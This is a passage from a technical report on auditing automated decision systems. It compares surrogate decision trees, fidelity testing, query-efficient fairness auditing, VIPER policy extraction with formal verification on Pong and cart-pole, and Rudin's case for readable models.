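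The third row is probably the most realistic. Many specifications permit more than one answer, such as a law that sets only a minimum payment. If the tree predicts 310 and the system pays 300, they disagree, though both payments may be lawful. Such differences weaken the tree's limit even though they have nothing to do with breaches. More generally, if the tree has no breaches, every breach found in the fidelity test is also a disagreement, so counting breaches never gives a weaker limit than counting disagreements in the same answers.

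At the benefit office, 3,000 direct tests would almost certainly find a wrongful refusal, while the 1,500 fidelity queries would have a 95% chance of finding one. If the queries used to grow the tree are a random sample of applicants, they can also count as direct tests. The tree is worth extra queries when it guides a search. In Sharma and Wehrheim's experiments, tree-guided search found breaches in more models than random testing did with a similar number of pairs.

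Rebuilding the system can also take fewer queries than random sampling when the auditor knows what form the system takes. Random sampling needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries to estimate a difference in approval rates to within $\varepsilon$. Yan and Zhang note that learning a linear classifier with $d$ features takes on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries under some well-behaved input distributions. For an error of one percentage point, ignoring constant factors, random sampling needs 10,000 queries, while learning the classifier needs about five per feature.

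*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* proposes a method that estimates only how a model's answers differ between groups. In its experiments, this method was generally more accurate after 1,000 queries than rebuilding the model or sampling directly. Rebuilding had almost no error when it identified the true model from a finite list of candidates, but it was easier to deceive. In a test on a linear model of the COMPAS data, a simulated owner had up to a 40% chance of falsifying each answer. This raised the error of rebuilding from 0 to 0.074, while the error of a group-comparison method designed to resist such an owner rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

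In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) estimate several properties of a model without rebuilding it. They choose queries using the model's Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly its answers depend on particular combinations of features. On several datasets, they estimated robustness and two kinds of fairness more accurately and with fewer queries than the methods they compared against.

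### Running the tree instead of the system

The gap between the tree and the system disappears if the owner replaces the system with the tree. If the benefit office ran the legal tree, the solver's proof would cover every applicant, including those nobody tested.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for controllers, which choose one action after another. Their program, VIPER, starts from a trained neural network that performs well and uses it as a teacher:

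1. Let the network control the task and record each state it meets, with the action it chooses.
2. Fit a CART tree to these records.
3. Let the tree control the task. Record the states it reaches, with the action the network would have chosen in each.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, give more weight to states where a mistake would be costly, and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

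The third step is needed because a small mistake by the tree can lead to a situation the network would never have got into, and the first records contain no advice about it. The weight of a state $s$ in the fourth step is

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward if the network stays in control, and $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward if the controller first takes action $a$ and then follows the network. The difference is what the worst possible action would cost.

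Fidelity alone would be a bad target here. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a controller that differs from the teacher in a single state gets no reward, while another that differs in almost every state gets nearly the full reward.

Bastani and colleagues verified trees for several simple tasks. In a toy version of the video game Pong, a ball bounces around the screen and a paddle has to stop it from falling out at the bottom. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and, like the network, played perfectly when they tried it out. The solver still found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. After they added one question to the tree, the solver proved that it never loses. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the same argument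 then applies again. The check took less than five seconds.

The original network did not have this flaw. An auditor who used the tree only as a surrogate would have replayed the case on the network, seen no failure, and discarded the case. Once the tree is in service, its own mistakes matter, even those the network does not make.

The other proofs were narrower. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, a three-node tree was enough for a perfect score. The solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a simplified model of how the cart moves. A separate proof of stability failed at first because neither the tree nor the network it was extracted from was stable, so Bastani and colleagues extracted another tree from a different teacher and verified its stability in a small region around the upright position.

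The trees did as well as the networks on these simple tasks. On a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. A tree that large is also hard to read.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, tried much smaller trees whose questions could also compare two features. With 64 nodes, their trees matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on half-cheetah, a simulated robot, but failed to control two others, Hopper and Walker2d. Kohler and colleagues also question the benefit of VIPER's weights. Bastani and colleagues had needed 769 nodes for perfect play in Pong with the weights and 7,967 without them. In Kohler and colleagues' version of the game,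 trees of equal size did about equally well either way. Kohler and colleagues suggest that their different kind of tree might explain this.

### The argument for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, owners should build a readable model from the start. An explanation that always matched a black box would make the black box unnecessary, since the owner could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If it matches the model 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is in the other 10%. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that a black box paired with a surrogate is hard to troubleshoot, since either could be at fault.

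Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or income. In one of her examples, three if-then rules based on age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for typing errors. If 1% of the entries in a 130-question form are wrong, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error.

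Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the results, they were able to find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

Liu and Yang's stroke models are consistent with this. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four kinds of model, gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 79.4% of the time. The neural network did so 78.9% of the time.

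But while *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) accepts that an equally accurate readable model may exist for a given problem, it says that finding one takes time, effort and possibly expert knowledge. It also allows that opaque models may be more accurate on a wider range of tasks, and a small tree was not enough for Hopper or Walker2d. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between accuracy and readability as still contested, partly because researchers lack an objective measure of how readable a model is. Rudin seems to have the stronger argument for tables of meaningful features, and the systems that auditors most often describe with trees use such tables.

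However, her advice is for owners and lawmakers, and an outside auditor can't carry it out. She sees profit as a major obstacle, since a company can hardly charge for each use of three published rules. The benefit office's software is already a tree with five leaves, so anyone could have spotted the hidden rule if the office had published the tree.

### Exact copies and access to the inside

If a tree is exactly equivalent to the system, the disagreement rate is zero for every input distribution. If that tree meets the specification, so does the system, including for small groups and pairs of inputs. Finding such a tree requires the assumptions and queries described in "When the system's exact rules can be recovered", and the auditor has to start again after an update. Checking someone else's claim of equivalence can also be hard. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that deciding whether a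 tree is equivalent to a given combination of trees is NP-hard, even for someone who can see both, as Vidal and Ferry note.

With access to the software, an auditor can skip the copy and give the office's own rules to the solver. The solver would immediately return a qualified recent mover under 25, even if no one suspected that group. With continued access, the auditor could also confirm that the version in use is the one they examined. Simulations by Goyal and colleagues indicated that access to the internals helps catch an owner who substitutes false answers.

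Seeing the weights seems to add much less when the aim is to describe a model that answers honestly. In experiments with simulated patients, Liu and Yang let GPT-6 Astra study neural networks either with the weights loaded in a calculation tool or with predictions alone. It found the planted relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and in all 12 without them. The largest networks had 38,401 weights, but when Astra had to read the weights without a tool, it was already unreliable at 3,457 weights. In the later stroke study, the mean R² of Astra's descriptions rose only from 0.947 to 0.951 when Liu and Yang gave it the weights of two networks trained on real data.

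The tasks in those experiments were to describe systems and find fairly large effects, which can be done with queries. A proof about every input requires access to the internals, and for a neural network it may also require a lot of computing. Bastani and colleagues compared a decision tree with a neural network on Pong by calculating how far the numbers describing a game state could change before the controller chose a different action. This took less than three seconds per state for the tree, which had 769 nodes. For the neural network, a specialised verification program took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.
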